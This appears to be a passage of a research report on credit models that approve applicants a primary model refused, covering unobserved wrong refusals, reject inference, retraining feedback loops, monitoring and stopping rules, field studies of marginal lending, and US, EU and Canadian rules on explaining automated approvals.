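| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the primary model | 7,400 | 6,800 | 600 | Yes |
| Approved by the second-look model | 860 | 720 | 140 | Yes |
| Refused after both models | 1,740 | 480 | 1,260 | No |

After a few years the lender has recorded all 740 wrong approvals as defaults, but it knows about none of the 480 wrong refusals. This can bias its later choices, because a manager who responds only to recorded mistakes will keep tightening the cutoff.

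Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and has the algorithm pick which of them to detain, until it releases as few people as a stricter judge would. The analyst can compare the algorithm's failures with the strict judge's because everyone the algorithm would release has a recorded outcome. A lender could use the same idea to check whether it should have approved only the best 600 of its 860 second-look borrowers. It could not test a more lenient cutoff this way, because that would include applicants it never lent to.

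### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists the usual approaches. A lender can add refused applicants to its data with guessed outcomes, give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants, or apply the patterns it sees among approved borrowers to refused applicants.

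Kozodoi and colleagues checked such methods against loans that Monedo had approved at random. They trained a model on Monedo's past borrowers, corrected the training data in nine ways, and measured the share of bad loans among the applicants each version rated safest. With no correction, the share was 23.9 percent. The best method, their own, reduced it to 22.1 percent, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4 percent. Five of the nine methods ranked below no correction when the team combined four measures of performance.

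They had more success correcting the test than the model. Their method gives each refused applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an older scorecard, and averages the results over many draws. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. They estimated that better testing would add about $29 of profit per loan, compared with about $3 from better training, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default.

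A second-look lender could use its primary model's scores for the draws, but it would then be assuming that the model is roughly right about the people it rejects. The program exists because the lender suspects that the model is wrong about many of them. Kozodoi and colleagues found that even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants, so this is still worth doing, although it doesn't provide independent evidence about wrong refusals.

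Other researchers doubt that the data can support a correction at all. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. It concludes that different assumptions about the refused applicants fit these records equally well, so the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct for. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions.

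The range of possible default rates among all applicants can be very wide. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that in 2012 the online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2.2 percent if every rejected applicant had received a loan and repaid it, and 88.6 percent if they had all defaulted. More years of the same records would not narrow this range.

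Mansouri narrows it with an explicit assumption. The analyst chooses a number, Γ, that limits how far the odds of default among unobserved applicants can differ from the odds among observed applicants with the same characteristics. If p is the observed default rate, the hidden rate must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

If p is 20 percent and Γ is 2, the hidden rate is between 11.1 and 33.3 percent. The analyst cannot estimate Γ from the data and has to justify it on other grounds, but a regulator can at least see the assumption and ask how a larger value would change the result.

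The method also requires that every type of applicant had some chance of approval, because it starts from an observed rate for each type. A second-look lender with a fixed cutoff gives applicants below it no chance, so it would have to approve a few of them before it could calculate these bounds.

### How retraining can narrow or distort later approvals

The gap matters more once the lender retrains its model on the loans that the model selected. Suppose delivery drivers have an 8 percent chance of default, and the second-look model approves anyone whose risk it estimates at 10 percent or below. It approves ten drivers in its first year. There is about a 19 percent chance that two or more of them default through bad luck alone. If that happens, a new model that used the observed default rate as its estimate would put the risk at 20 percent or higher and refuse the next driver. The lender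 would then make no more loans to drivers and collect no data that could correct the estimate.

If the first ten drivers all repay, the model may underestimate their risk, but the lender keeps lending to them and later defaults correct the mistake. An overestimate of a group's risk can last indefinitely, because the lender may stop lending to the group and get no new repayment data. Real models share information across groups, which reduces this effect. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that a lender that approves only people above its current threshold can end up setting that threshold too high.

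*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates an extreme case in which a model is trained on data with no good outcomes for a group making up 15 percent of the population. The model refused everyone in that group and kept doing so through every round of retraining. A lender might not notice, because the flawed model scored slightly better than a model that started from representative data when both were tested on the data the system had collected. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.811, compared with 0.795 for the other model. On the whole population, the flawed model scored 0.660 and the other 0.756.

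Retraining can also make a lender too generous. This happens when past approvals depended on information missing from the training data. Suppose the lender retrains its primary model on all 8,260 borrowers, using only their credit files. Because it lacks the bank data used to select the 860 second-look borrowers, the new model will predict that people with weak credit files default about 16 percent of the time, when the rate for the whole rejected pool is 53.8 percent. It will then approve many similar applicants without a check of their bank accounts. To avoid this, the lender can keep second-look loans out of the primary model's training data, or at least mark them.

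Reject inference may not help here either. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, also from 2026, which found that when lenders retrain a model repeatedly, reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases a model is meant to find that it does find. For example, if 10 of 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 90 percent accurate but finds none of the defaulters.

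### What lenders learn from refusal notices

Notices bring in information that repayment records do not contain. In an example from FinRegLab, a notice cites a default on a student loan that the consumer never took out. The consumer can dispute the record within days, without waiting for anyone to default. FinRegLab does not estimate how many errors notices uncover.

Applicants mostly report errors that hurt them. Suppose a fault in the bank data feed halves the recorded income of 50 people in the rejected pool and doubles that of another 50. Most of the first group fail the second look. If their notices mention low deposits, some will object, and several similar objections should lead the lender to the fault. The second group are more likely to get loans, and those who do receive no reasons to dispute. If the fault only inflated income, the lender would receive no disputes about it and might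 discover it only through defaults.

Lenders that don't mention the second-look model in their notices don't receive objections even from the first group. They may welcome fewer complaints, but they also learn less from their customers.

FinRegLab reports that some banks also track how often each refusal reason appears, because a sudden change can mean that the applicants, the lender's credit policy or the model has changed. For example, if "short credit history" rises from 20 to 35 percent of refusals in a month, the cause may be a marketing campaign aimed at students or a file that failed to load. Approvals by an opaque model produce no comparable list of reasons. No rule prevents the lender from calculating post hoc explanations for approved applicants, but it would have to validate them first.

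A lender can also monitor the model's inputs. Many banks use a population stability index, which measures how far a variable's distribution has moved from its starting point. FinRegLab warns that tracking hundreds or thousands of variables this way produces many alerts about changes that hardly affect the model, so some banks give more weight to the most predictive variables. This requires knowing which variables matter most to the model overall. A lender may know this reasonably well even when it cannot explain individual decisions.

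### Recording results by stage

The simplest safeguard is to record which model approved each loan, with the model's version, the score and the date. In the example, the lender's default rate rises from 8.1 to 9.0 percent, and a lender without these records might blame the economy. The records would let it see that the rate is still 8.1 percent among the primary model's borrowers and 16.3 percent among the rest. They cost little to keep, and a regulator with the power to request them could make the same comparison.

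These figures are less precise than they look. For a default rate p among n loans, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 140 defaults among 860 loans, the interval runs from 13.8 to 18.7 percent, which is precise enough to show that a model is badly wrong. If the model had predicted a 10 percent default rate, the lender could be confident that the model underestimated the risk, even if no individual decision could be explained. The lender would still not know whether the cause was faulty data, a weaker economy or the winner's curse.

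For smaller groups the interval is much wider. Among 100 second-look borrowers with the same default rate, it runs from about 9 to 23.5 percent, so a lender could easily miss a serious problem affecting one kind of applicant. A regulator could narrow the interval by pooling records from similar programs. Ten programs of 860 loans each would give an interval of less than one percentage point either way, although pooling could hide one bad model among nine good ones.

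Results also arrive late. If the lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years, it will not have final results for all of the first year's loans until three years after the program began. By then, a lender that had unknowingly chosen the weaker credit-file model would have made 2,490 second-look loans, and about 1,050 of those borrowers would eventually default.

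The lender should get a warning sooner if it compares loans of the same age. The figures here assume that defaults arrive evenly over a loan's first two years. After one year, about 4 percent of the bank-account model's borrowers would have defaulted, compared with 10.5 percent of the credit-file model's. A single default rate for all loans can mislead, especially in a growing program. If the lender made 860 second-look loans in its first year and 1,720 in its second, the combined rate at the end of the second year would be only 6.8 percent even if 16.3 percent of the loans would eventually default, because most of them would still be new.

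### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Before the program starts, a lender can also decide what default rate will end it, because the people responsible for the program will have a reason to explain away bad results once it is running. FinRegLab describes monitoring plans that list what a bank will track and what it will do if performance changes substantially. Such a plan could include this stopping rule.

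Suppose the lender earns $225 on each repaid second-look loan and loses $900 on each default. It breaks even at a 20 percent default rate, so it decides to stop making these loans if more than 20 percent of a full year's loans default. With 860 loans in the year, the rule would almost never be triggered if the true default rate is 16.3 percent, and would be triggered about 92 percent of the time if the true rate is 22 percent.

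The same rule works badly if the lender applies it to each month's loans separately. A month has only about 72 loans, so even with a true default rate of 16.3 percent, in nearly one month out of five more than a fifth of them would default. Over twelve months, the lender would have about a 90 percent chance of stopping a program that was performing as expected. It could use a higher threshold for small samples, but it would then react more slowly when the model is failing.

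A rule based on defaults doesn't count wrong refusals, so a second-look model that approved only ten very safe applicants a year would pass it. The 20 percent threshold also protects the lender's profit, and one meant to protect borrowers might have to be lower.

### Silent scoring and swap sets

The lender can also run the second-look model on everyone but act on its scores only for the rejected pool. It can then compare the unused scores of the 7,400 borrowers with their later repayment. In the example, the bank-account model would have refused 760 of them, of whom 240 default and 520 repay. At the earlier figures of $100 earned on each repaid primary loan and $900 lost on each default, refusing all 760 would have raised profit by $164,000.

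Silent scoring provides useful evidence about whether to give the model a larger role. FinRegLab notes that banks may treat the use of an existing model for a new purpose as a significant change that requires further validation. But silent scoring does not measure how the 1,740 would have repaid, and a good result among people the primary model accepted does not establish a good result among those it rejected. If the model needs bank records, silent scoring also reduces privacy, because the lender would have to ask 7,400 people for data that it does not need to approve them. The lender would also have a prediction that some of the people it is about to approve will default.

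Silent scores also allow a full swap-set analysis, whereas a second look alone identifies only the people the new model would add. Before any loan is due, the lender can see whether the 860 are unusually young, live in particular areas or share an odd feature that might indicate a data error. It can also compare approval rates between groups because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, this does not require repayment data. Approval rates alone do not show whether the model refuses good borrowers more often in one group than in another.

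### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can directly measure wrong refusals only by making new loans to people below the cutoff. Suppose it approves 100 of the 1,740, chosen at random. About 72 would default and 28 would repay. The lender could then estimate that between about 330 and 640 of the 1,740 would have repaid. This estimate is rough (the true number in the example is 480), but the lender could not have made one from any amount of data on approved borrowers.

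The experiment would lose the lender about $58,500 at the second-look figures above, more than the $36,000 it earns on its 860 ordinary second-look loans. It could also harm borrowers. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 1,300 bad loans, and Chien and colleagues warn that random approval may be unethical in lending because it can damage people's credit. This objection is stronger when the lender already expects most of the people it selects to default.

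A lender can limit its losses by making test loans only to applicants just below the cutoff. If 30 percent of them default, 100 loans would cost about $11,250. Yang and colleagues recommend such a lower bound, and also consider offering very small loans or low card limits first. These tests cost less but are less informative, because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. Neither approach measures wrong refusals far below the cutoff, where people with unusual records may be most likely to stay shut out of credit.

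A lender can learn more from a small sample by choosing the most informative cases. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid some of the outcomes, then revealed them selectively. Revealing the most informative 16 percent removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16 percent for a random selection. But those outcomes already existed, whereas a lender has to make a loan to a refused applicant before there is an outcome to reveal.

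Chien and colleagues also tested an alternative called recourse, in which the lender tells refused applicants what they could change to get approved, then lends to those who make the change. This gives the lender data on groups it would otherwise never observe. In their simulations, recourse worked best when the change also made people more likely to repay. They suggest combining it with random approvals when the lender does not know which factors improve repayment. A lender with an opaque second-look model would struggle to offer recourse because it cannot reliably tell applicants what to change.

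## Who pays for a wrong approval, and which rules reach it?

In the running example, the lender uses the bank-account model for its second look and lends to 140 people who then default, which harms them as well as the lender. Defenders of the approvals-only design can argue that these borrowers received money they had asked for, and that some would have fallen behind on other debts anyway. To test this argument, researchers need to compare borrowers with similar applicants who did not get a loan. Three studies have done this for people at or just below a lender's approval line, with conflicting results.

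### A randomized second look in South Africa

The closest match to a second-look program is a 2004 experiment in South Africa, reported in *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008). Karlan and Zinman ran it with a large, profitable lender to the working poor, whose managers suspected that branch staff were refusing too many people. For two months, loan officers in eight branches sorted the new applicants they rejected into 705 "egregious" cases, such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve and 462 for them to keep rejecting. Nobody told the applicants about the experiment.

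The officers approved only 53 percent of the applicants they were told to approve, partly because bad loans could reduce their pay. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they got a loan. The effect on people who borrowed would be roughly twice as large as the differences below.

Nearly all the loans ran for four months at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 200 percent. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470. The median loan was $127, about 40 percent of the median borrower's monthly income. An independent firm surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months after they applied, when the original loans were already due.

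Applicants selected for reconsideration were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the comparison group, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Their incomes were also higher. Everyone in the experiment had a confirmed job at the start, so the loans probably helped people keep working, for example by paying for transport. Measures of mental health were worse, mainly because of stress. A combined index of all the outcomes still improved slightly, and credit scores were no worse up to 27 months later.

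Borrowers repaid about 71.5 percent of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4 percent of the lender's ordinary first loans. The lender earned an estimated $32 on each marginal loan, less than on its ordinary loans. Karlan and Zinman call the exact profit figures speculative.

### Marginal applicants in Bosnia

In *The Impacts of Microcredit*, Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues (2012) tested a similar change at a Bosnian microfinance lender, with much worse results for the lender. Loan officers chose applicants they would normally refuse but might accept if they took slightly more risk. Most lacked enough collateral or failed some other requirement. The officers left out people with bad credit histories or too much debt. The researchers then offered loans to a random half of 1,196 such applicants, all of whom knew they were in a study.

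The loans averaged about $1,000 over 57 weeks at 22 percent APR, and the lender intended them for business. Fourteen months after the first survey, households in the loan group were somewhat more likely to run a business and less likely to earn wages, but their total income had not risen. Consumption per person was about 15 percent lower than in the comparison group and savings were 36 percent lower, although neither difference was individually statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers think many families added their own money to the loan to reach the minimum needed for an investment, but they cannot rule out that some were cutting back to make repayments.

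The lender wrote off 26 percent of the marginal loans, compared with 9 percent of its regular loans from the same period. Its annual return was about −11 percent on the marginal loans and 13 percent on the regular ones. On average, each marginal borrower cost the lender $268. The experiment coincided with the financial crisis of 2008–09, but regular borrowers faced the same crisis.

Marginal borrowers whom the loan officers had described as competent or trustworthy were less likely to default. Age, sex, marital status and economic status did not explain why marginal borrowers defaulted more often than regular ones. The officers had apparently noticed something that these facts did not capture, and a second-look model without their notes could easily miss it.

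### Payday-loan cutoffs in the UK

*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, reports the least favorable results for borrowers. It uses data on almost every UK payday loan from 2012 and 2013. These loans averaged £260 for 17 days, at an APR of around 500 percent. Lenders typically decided by computer, comparing a credit score with a fixed cutoff that applicants did not know.

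Applicants just above the cutoff are almost identical to those just below it but much more likely to get a loan, so researchers can attribute a difference in later outcomes at the cutoff to the loan. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. In data on about 735,000 first-time applicants, passing the cutoff raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. The data covered nearly the whole market, so the researchers could also see whether a refused applicant had borrowed from another payday lender.

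In the first few months, borrowers were slightly less likely to default on other debts or exceed their overdraft limits. But six to twelve months after applying, they were more likely to exceed an overdraft limit and 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on some other kind of credit, an increase of about two-thirds. They had taken on more personal loans and credit card debt, and a larger share of their total debt was in default, so the problem was not just that they owed more.

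The harm appeared smaller among people with higher credit scores, but Gathergood and colleagues warn that this comparison is less reliable because it does not use the cutoff. They also drew their data from credit files, so they could not tell whether a loan had paid for something urgent, such as a car repair.

### Why the results differ

| | South Africa | Bosnia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loan | $127 for 4 months | $1,000 for 57 weeks | £260 for 17 days |
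| APR | 200% | 22% | About 500% |
| Who chose the borrowers? | Loan officers, after a random prompt | A random draw from applicants officers had picked out | A score cutoff |
| Main evidence on borrowers | Survey of work, income, food and health | Survey of business, income and spending | Credit files |
| Result for borrowers | Better on average, with more stress | More business activity, no rise in income | More missed payments and defaults |
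| Result for the lender | Small profit | Loss | Not measured |

The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. A loan can keep someone in work and also cause them to miss a payment on a credit card, and the UK researchers could have seen only the missed payment. The South African study did check credit scores, though, and found no decline.

How borrowers were selected probably matters too. In South Africa, loan officers removed the worst cases and then declined to lend to almost half of the people the computer had selected, so the borrowers were the applicants an experienced employee was most willing to accept. Automated UK lenders often had no such review by employees. UK payday customers also borrowed repeatedly, averaging about six loans a year, so the UK study partly measures the effect of access to a series of loans.

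The price of the loans helps explain who bore the losses. If defaulters repaid nothing and the lenders had no other costs, the South African lender, which earned 470 rand on each 1,000-rand loan that was repaid, would break even with 32 percent of borrowers defaulting. The Bosnian lender earned roughly 13 percent of the amount lent over the life of a loan, so it would break even at about 12 percent. Both had serious repayment problems on more than a quarter of their marginal loans. Interest from the borrowers who repaid covered the losses in South Africa, while the lender absorbed them in Bosnia.

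None of the studies isolates the effect of a wrong approval. Each estimates the average effect of access to a loan across people who repaid and people who did not. Suppose 72 of 100 borrowers each gain $100 from a loan, and the other 28 each lose $150. The average gain is $30, even though 28 borrowers are worse off. The South African averages could combine gains and losses in a similar way.

Mann, a law professor, compared changes in the credit scores of US payday borrowers who defaulted with changes for those who did not, and found hardly any difference. This suggests that a payday default may damage a credit record less than regulators assumed. The loans could still have hurt both groups, because the study compared borrowers only with other borrowers.

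### How far the results apply to US second looks

Unusually, the studies cover marginal customers, the applicants who matter for a second look. Morduch (2020) criticizes broad conclusions from microcredit trials because the trials concentrate on these customers and were never designed to measure the average effect of microcredit.

But a US bank's personal loan usually costs far less than a payday loan and lasts for years, so a wrong approval may involve thousands of dollars and take longer to show. The UK results also no longer describe the UK payday market, because since January 2015 the UK has capped prices, limited how often borrowers can extend a loan, and enforced affordability checks more strictly.

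A second-look model may also approve people well below the primary model's cutoff. Some systems would classify someone with a very low credit score but steady bank deposits as an "egregious" rejection, while others would classify them as a safe borrower. The studies provide little evidence about such people.

A US lender could apply the UK method to its own second-look program by comparing the later credit files of applicants just above the cutoff with those of applicants just below it, to see whether the loan led to trouble with other debts. This would measure harm that the lender's own default rate leaves out, such as when a borrower misses payments on an old loan to repay the new one. A single lender would probably have too few applicants near the cutoff, so the comparison would need records pooled across lenders.

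### When US law requires a check on ability to repay

Federal law does regulate some approvals, depending on the type of loan.

| Product | Federal duty before approval |
|---|---|
| Most home loans | Reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay, based on verified information |
| Credit cards, including limit increases | Consideration of the customer's ability to make the minimum payments |
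| Other personal loans and car loans | No general ability-to-repay rule |

The mortgage rule dates from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. A lender must consider eight factors, including income or assets, employment, other debts and credit history, and must verify the information using reasonably reliable third-party records. Lenders get legal protection for "qualified mortgages", but the protection is weaker for high-priced loans. A borrower can sue over a violation to recover the interest and fees paid, and can raise the violation as a defense if the lender forecloses.

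A mortgage lender could still use an opaque model to help choose whom to approve, but a good score alone would not satisfy the rule. The lender has to assess the required factors and keep evidence that it did so. This is the closest US law comes to requiring reasons for an approval, although the lender does not have to give the borrower those reasons.

The card rule, from the Credit CARD Act of 2009, is weaker. An issuer must consider whether the customer can make the required minimum payments, given their income or assets and existing obligations. If a card has a $5,000 limit and a minimum payment of $150 on a full balance, the issuer must consider whether the customer can afford the $150, but not whether they could ever pay off the $5,000. It can usually rely on the income the customer reports, and may also estimate income with a statistical model. The rule covers limit increases too, including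 the many that banks make on their own initiative without owing anyone an explanation.

No equivalent federal rule covers most unsecured personal loans, which are important to second-look programs such as Pagaya's. In 2017 the CFPB adopted an ability-to-repay requirement for payday and similar loans, but revoked it in 2020, before lenders had to comply. Many states still cap interest rates or license lenders, and a federal law caps the cost of many loans to military families at 36 percent. Federal safety standards also expect banks to consider a borrower's overall financial condition and resources before lending, but these standards protect the bank's solvency, and a borrower cannot use them to cancel an unaffordable loan.

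Approval errors are therefore regulated for mortgages, partly regulated for cards, and almost unregulated for personal loans if one counts only specific federal rules.

### Unfair practices and discrimination

General consumer law covers some of what those specific rules leave out. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. It can be abusive if the lender takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding or inability to protect their own interests.

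In the running example, a regulator probably would not find the second look as a whole unfair under the unfairness test. The 140 defaulters may have suffered substantial injury, but 720 other people got loans they could repay. The regulator would have a stronger case if the lender knew that a particular group was likely to default and lent to them anyway because the price made it profitable. With the weaker credit-file model, 42 percent of second-look borrowers default, and a lender that kept approving them after seeing that figure could hardly claim that it didn't expect the defaults.

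State law can reach such lending too. In 2008 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an order restricting foreclosures by the subprime mortgage lender Fremont. The court reasoned that making certain loans was probably unfair under the state's consumer protection law because Fremont should have recognized that they were likely to fail once their low introductory rates ended. The case concerned identifiable loan features. If an opaque model had chosen the borrowers, it would be harder to show which features made the loans likely to fail, but the lender's default forecasts could still be evidence of what it knew.

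These bans act mainly after the harm has happened. Individuals cannot sue under the Dodd-Frank provision, and the CFPB has cut back its enforcement. State attorneys general can enforce the federal ban against many companies, and many state laws let consumers sue.

Discrimination law also applies to approvals, because ECOA covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", including the price. A lender would violate it by intentionally approving white applicants on a second look more readily than Black applicants with similar records, or by intentionally charging the Black applicants more. Some courts have also accepted "reverse redlining" claims, in which the approval is part of the harm because the lender targets a minority group for loans on unfair terms.

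Discrimination in loan terms is hard to prove because an applicant who gets a loan at 24 percent does not know that the same model gave someone similar a loan at 16 percent. The 2026 change to Regulation B also removed support for claims based only on unequal effects, so the lender's intentions matter more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, records a consumer advocate's concern that AI used in marketing could steer people toward inferior or costlier credit. Approval counts alone would not reveal this, because people steered toward worse loans would still be counted as approved.

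### Model risk management after April 2026

Bank supervisors expected banks to test their models long before machine learning became common, and they still do, whether a model approves or refuses applicants. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a typical second-look model.

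Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design makes sense, comparing its predictions with what later happened, and monitoring whether it still works as conditions change. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind some models may not be practical, and that banks may instead use measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. A bank can therefore validate an opaque model without being able to state the reasons for each decision. The agencies also recommend further analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose.

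How much work a bank does on a model depends on the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning its importance to the bank's decisions. Portfolio size is one way to measure exposure. The second-look model in the example accounts for only about 10 percent of the lender's loans but 19 percent of the defaults (140 out of 740), so a bank that judged materiality by loan volume alone could give it too little attention. If the bank classed the model as immaterial, the guidance suggests that it might do little more than list the model and monitor its performance.

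This concern has some basis in practice. GAO describes an OCC review of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many had satisfactory risk management, but some had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks and looser governance. The banks gave reasons for the ratings, but the OCC recommended that they also consider reputational, compliance and operational risks. GAO does not report whether any of these models made credit decisions.

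The new guidance also sets no enforceable standards. The agencies write that a bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.

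The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under this definition, a borrower's unaffordable debt matters mainly when the price of the loans does not cover the bank's losses.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The three agencies plan to ask for public comments on model risk and banks' use of AI, so they may revise their expectations again.

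### The credit union that approved loans instantly

In one case, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) intervened over AI approvals without relying on a refusal or a missing notice. It sent a formal letter to a credit union about a program that used AI to approve loans instantly. According to GAO, the program skipped traditional underwriting steps such as verifying income. NCUA objected to insufficient governance, reporting and risk mitigation.

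NCUA regional directors send this type of letter to credit unions with serious or persistent problems that ordinary supervision has not resolved. It is an informal action, not a fine or a court order. GAO does not name the credit union, describe its model or report how the loans performed, and the program may not have been a second look. The case is therefore evidence about supervision, but it provides little evidence about whether opaque models select bad borrowers.

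It does contradict the idea that approvals need no review. Approved applicants had little reason to complain, but NCUA could object to the missing checks, because a credit union that lends without verifying income may put its members' savings at risk.

But NCUA has weaker tools than the bank regulators. GAO found that its model risk guidance, last updated in 2016, covered only models of interest rate risk. NCUA also cannot examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, because its authority to do so expired at the end of 2001. Credit unions often buy AI systems because they cannot afford to build them. An NCUA examiner can ask a credit union why it trusts a vendor's approvals, but cannot inspect the vendor to check the answer. GAO recommended broader guidance, and NCUA generally agreed. GAO also asked Congress again to consider restoring the authority over vendors. NCUA's chairman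 warned that restoring it could reduce the services available to credit unions.

### Do approved applicants have a right to an explanation elsewhere?

The main explanation duty in US federal law applies when a lender takes adverse action, but some newer laws apply when a lender uses automation. These newer laws differ on whether a person who gets the loan can ask how the lender decided.

| Law | What triggers the right to an explanation? | Does it cover an approved applicant? |
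|---|---|---|
| EU revised Consumer Credit Directive | A creditworthiness assessment that uses automated processing of personal data | Yes, on request |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on high-risk AI that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Only in limited cases |
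| California's automated-decision rules | Automated decisions to provide or deny services such as lending | Yes in principle, but exemptions remove most loan data |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | An adverse decision in which high-risk AI was a substantial factor | No, only a general notice |

The EU adopted the revised **Consumer Credit Directive** in 2023 and required member states to apply it from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review by a person. The directive does not limit the right to an explanation to rejected applicants, though it includes a separate duty to inform them.

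In the running example, an EU lender would have to explain its assessment to any of the 860 second-look borrowers who asked, even if it used the opaque model only for approvals. The directive also covers wrong approvals directly, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A US lender has no comparable general duty when it makes a personal loan.

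The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Approving a loan has a legal effect because it creates a binding contract, and the GDPR does not require the effect to be adverse. By contrast, the EU's data-protection law for the police refers to an "adverse legal effect". The GDPR's wording therefore favors the approved applicant, although a lender could argue that refusals were the main concern, since the regulation's own example is an automatic refusal of online credit.

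Two decisions by the EU's Court of Justice make this right more useful. In 2023 the court held that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which matters when an outside firm supplies the second-look model. In 2025 it held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The 2025 case arose from a refused mobile phone contract, and neither decision involved someone who had been approved and wanted to know why.

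**Article 86 of the AI Act** entitles people to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. Credit scoring counts as high-risk AI, but the person must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A borrower in severe financial distress might try to meet that condition, but someone with an ordinary unaffordable loan would struggle. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the Consumer Credit Directive will usually matter more. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2027 at the latest.

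California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules cover the "provision or denial" of lending services, so they apply to approvals. A consumer can ask how the system reached its result. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects from someone applying for a personal loan. It also exempts much of the information in credit reports. An approved borrower will therefore rarely be able to use this right against a lender.

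Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, limits the duty to explain in nearly the same way as ECOA. A company that uses high-risk AI for a lending decision must tell consumers in advance, but it must provide reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal only after an adverse decision. Legislators later moved the starting date from February to June 30, 2026, while they debated changes to the law. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what they first chose to require than of what lenders must do today.

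A right to an explanation after approval is most useful if the borrower can still back out. Suppose a faulty data feed doubles an applicant's recorded income, and the second-look model approves a loan whose repayments take half of their actual pay. Under the EU directive, an applicant who thinks to ask for an explanation can notice the wrong income and withdraw from the agreement within 14 days by returning the money with interest.

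## What happened where public bodies and insurers automated only favorable decisions?

Canada's immigration department and a US Medicare pilot both let software grant some requests but require a person to make every refusal. In Canada, officers who checked a sample of the software's approvals agreed with nearly all of them, but there is little evidence about how the system affects the people it does not approve. In the Medicare pilot, requiring a person to make refusals did not prevent delays or disputed denials. Neither case is a good test of using an opaque model this way, because Canada chose a model that people can read and the Medicare contractors have disclosed little about theirs.

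### How Canada sorts visitor-visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced its system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, which accounted for just over half of visitor-visa applications that year. In 2022 it added a model for all other countries. An applicant must be eligible, which includes satisfying an officer that they will leave Canada on time, and admissible, which covers matters such as crime and security. The software can approve only eligibility.

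Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the steps, drawing on interviews with government staff:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out applications that need a person's attention, such as one for a child traveling alone who needs a consent letter.
2. A machine learning model sorts the rest into three tiers. It approves the eligibility of Tier 1, the simplest cases, such as a returning visitor with a good travel record.
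3. Officers decide the eligibility of everyone else.
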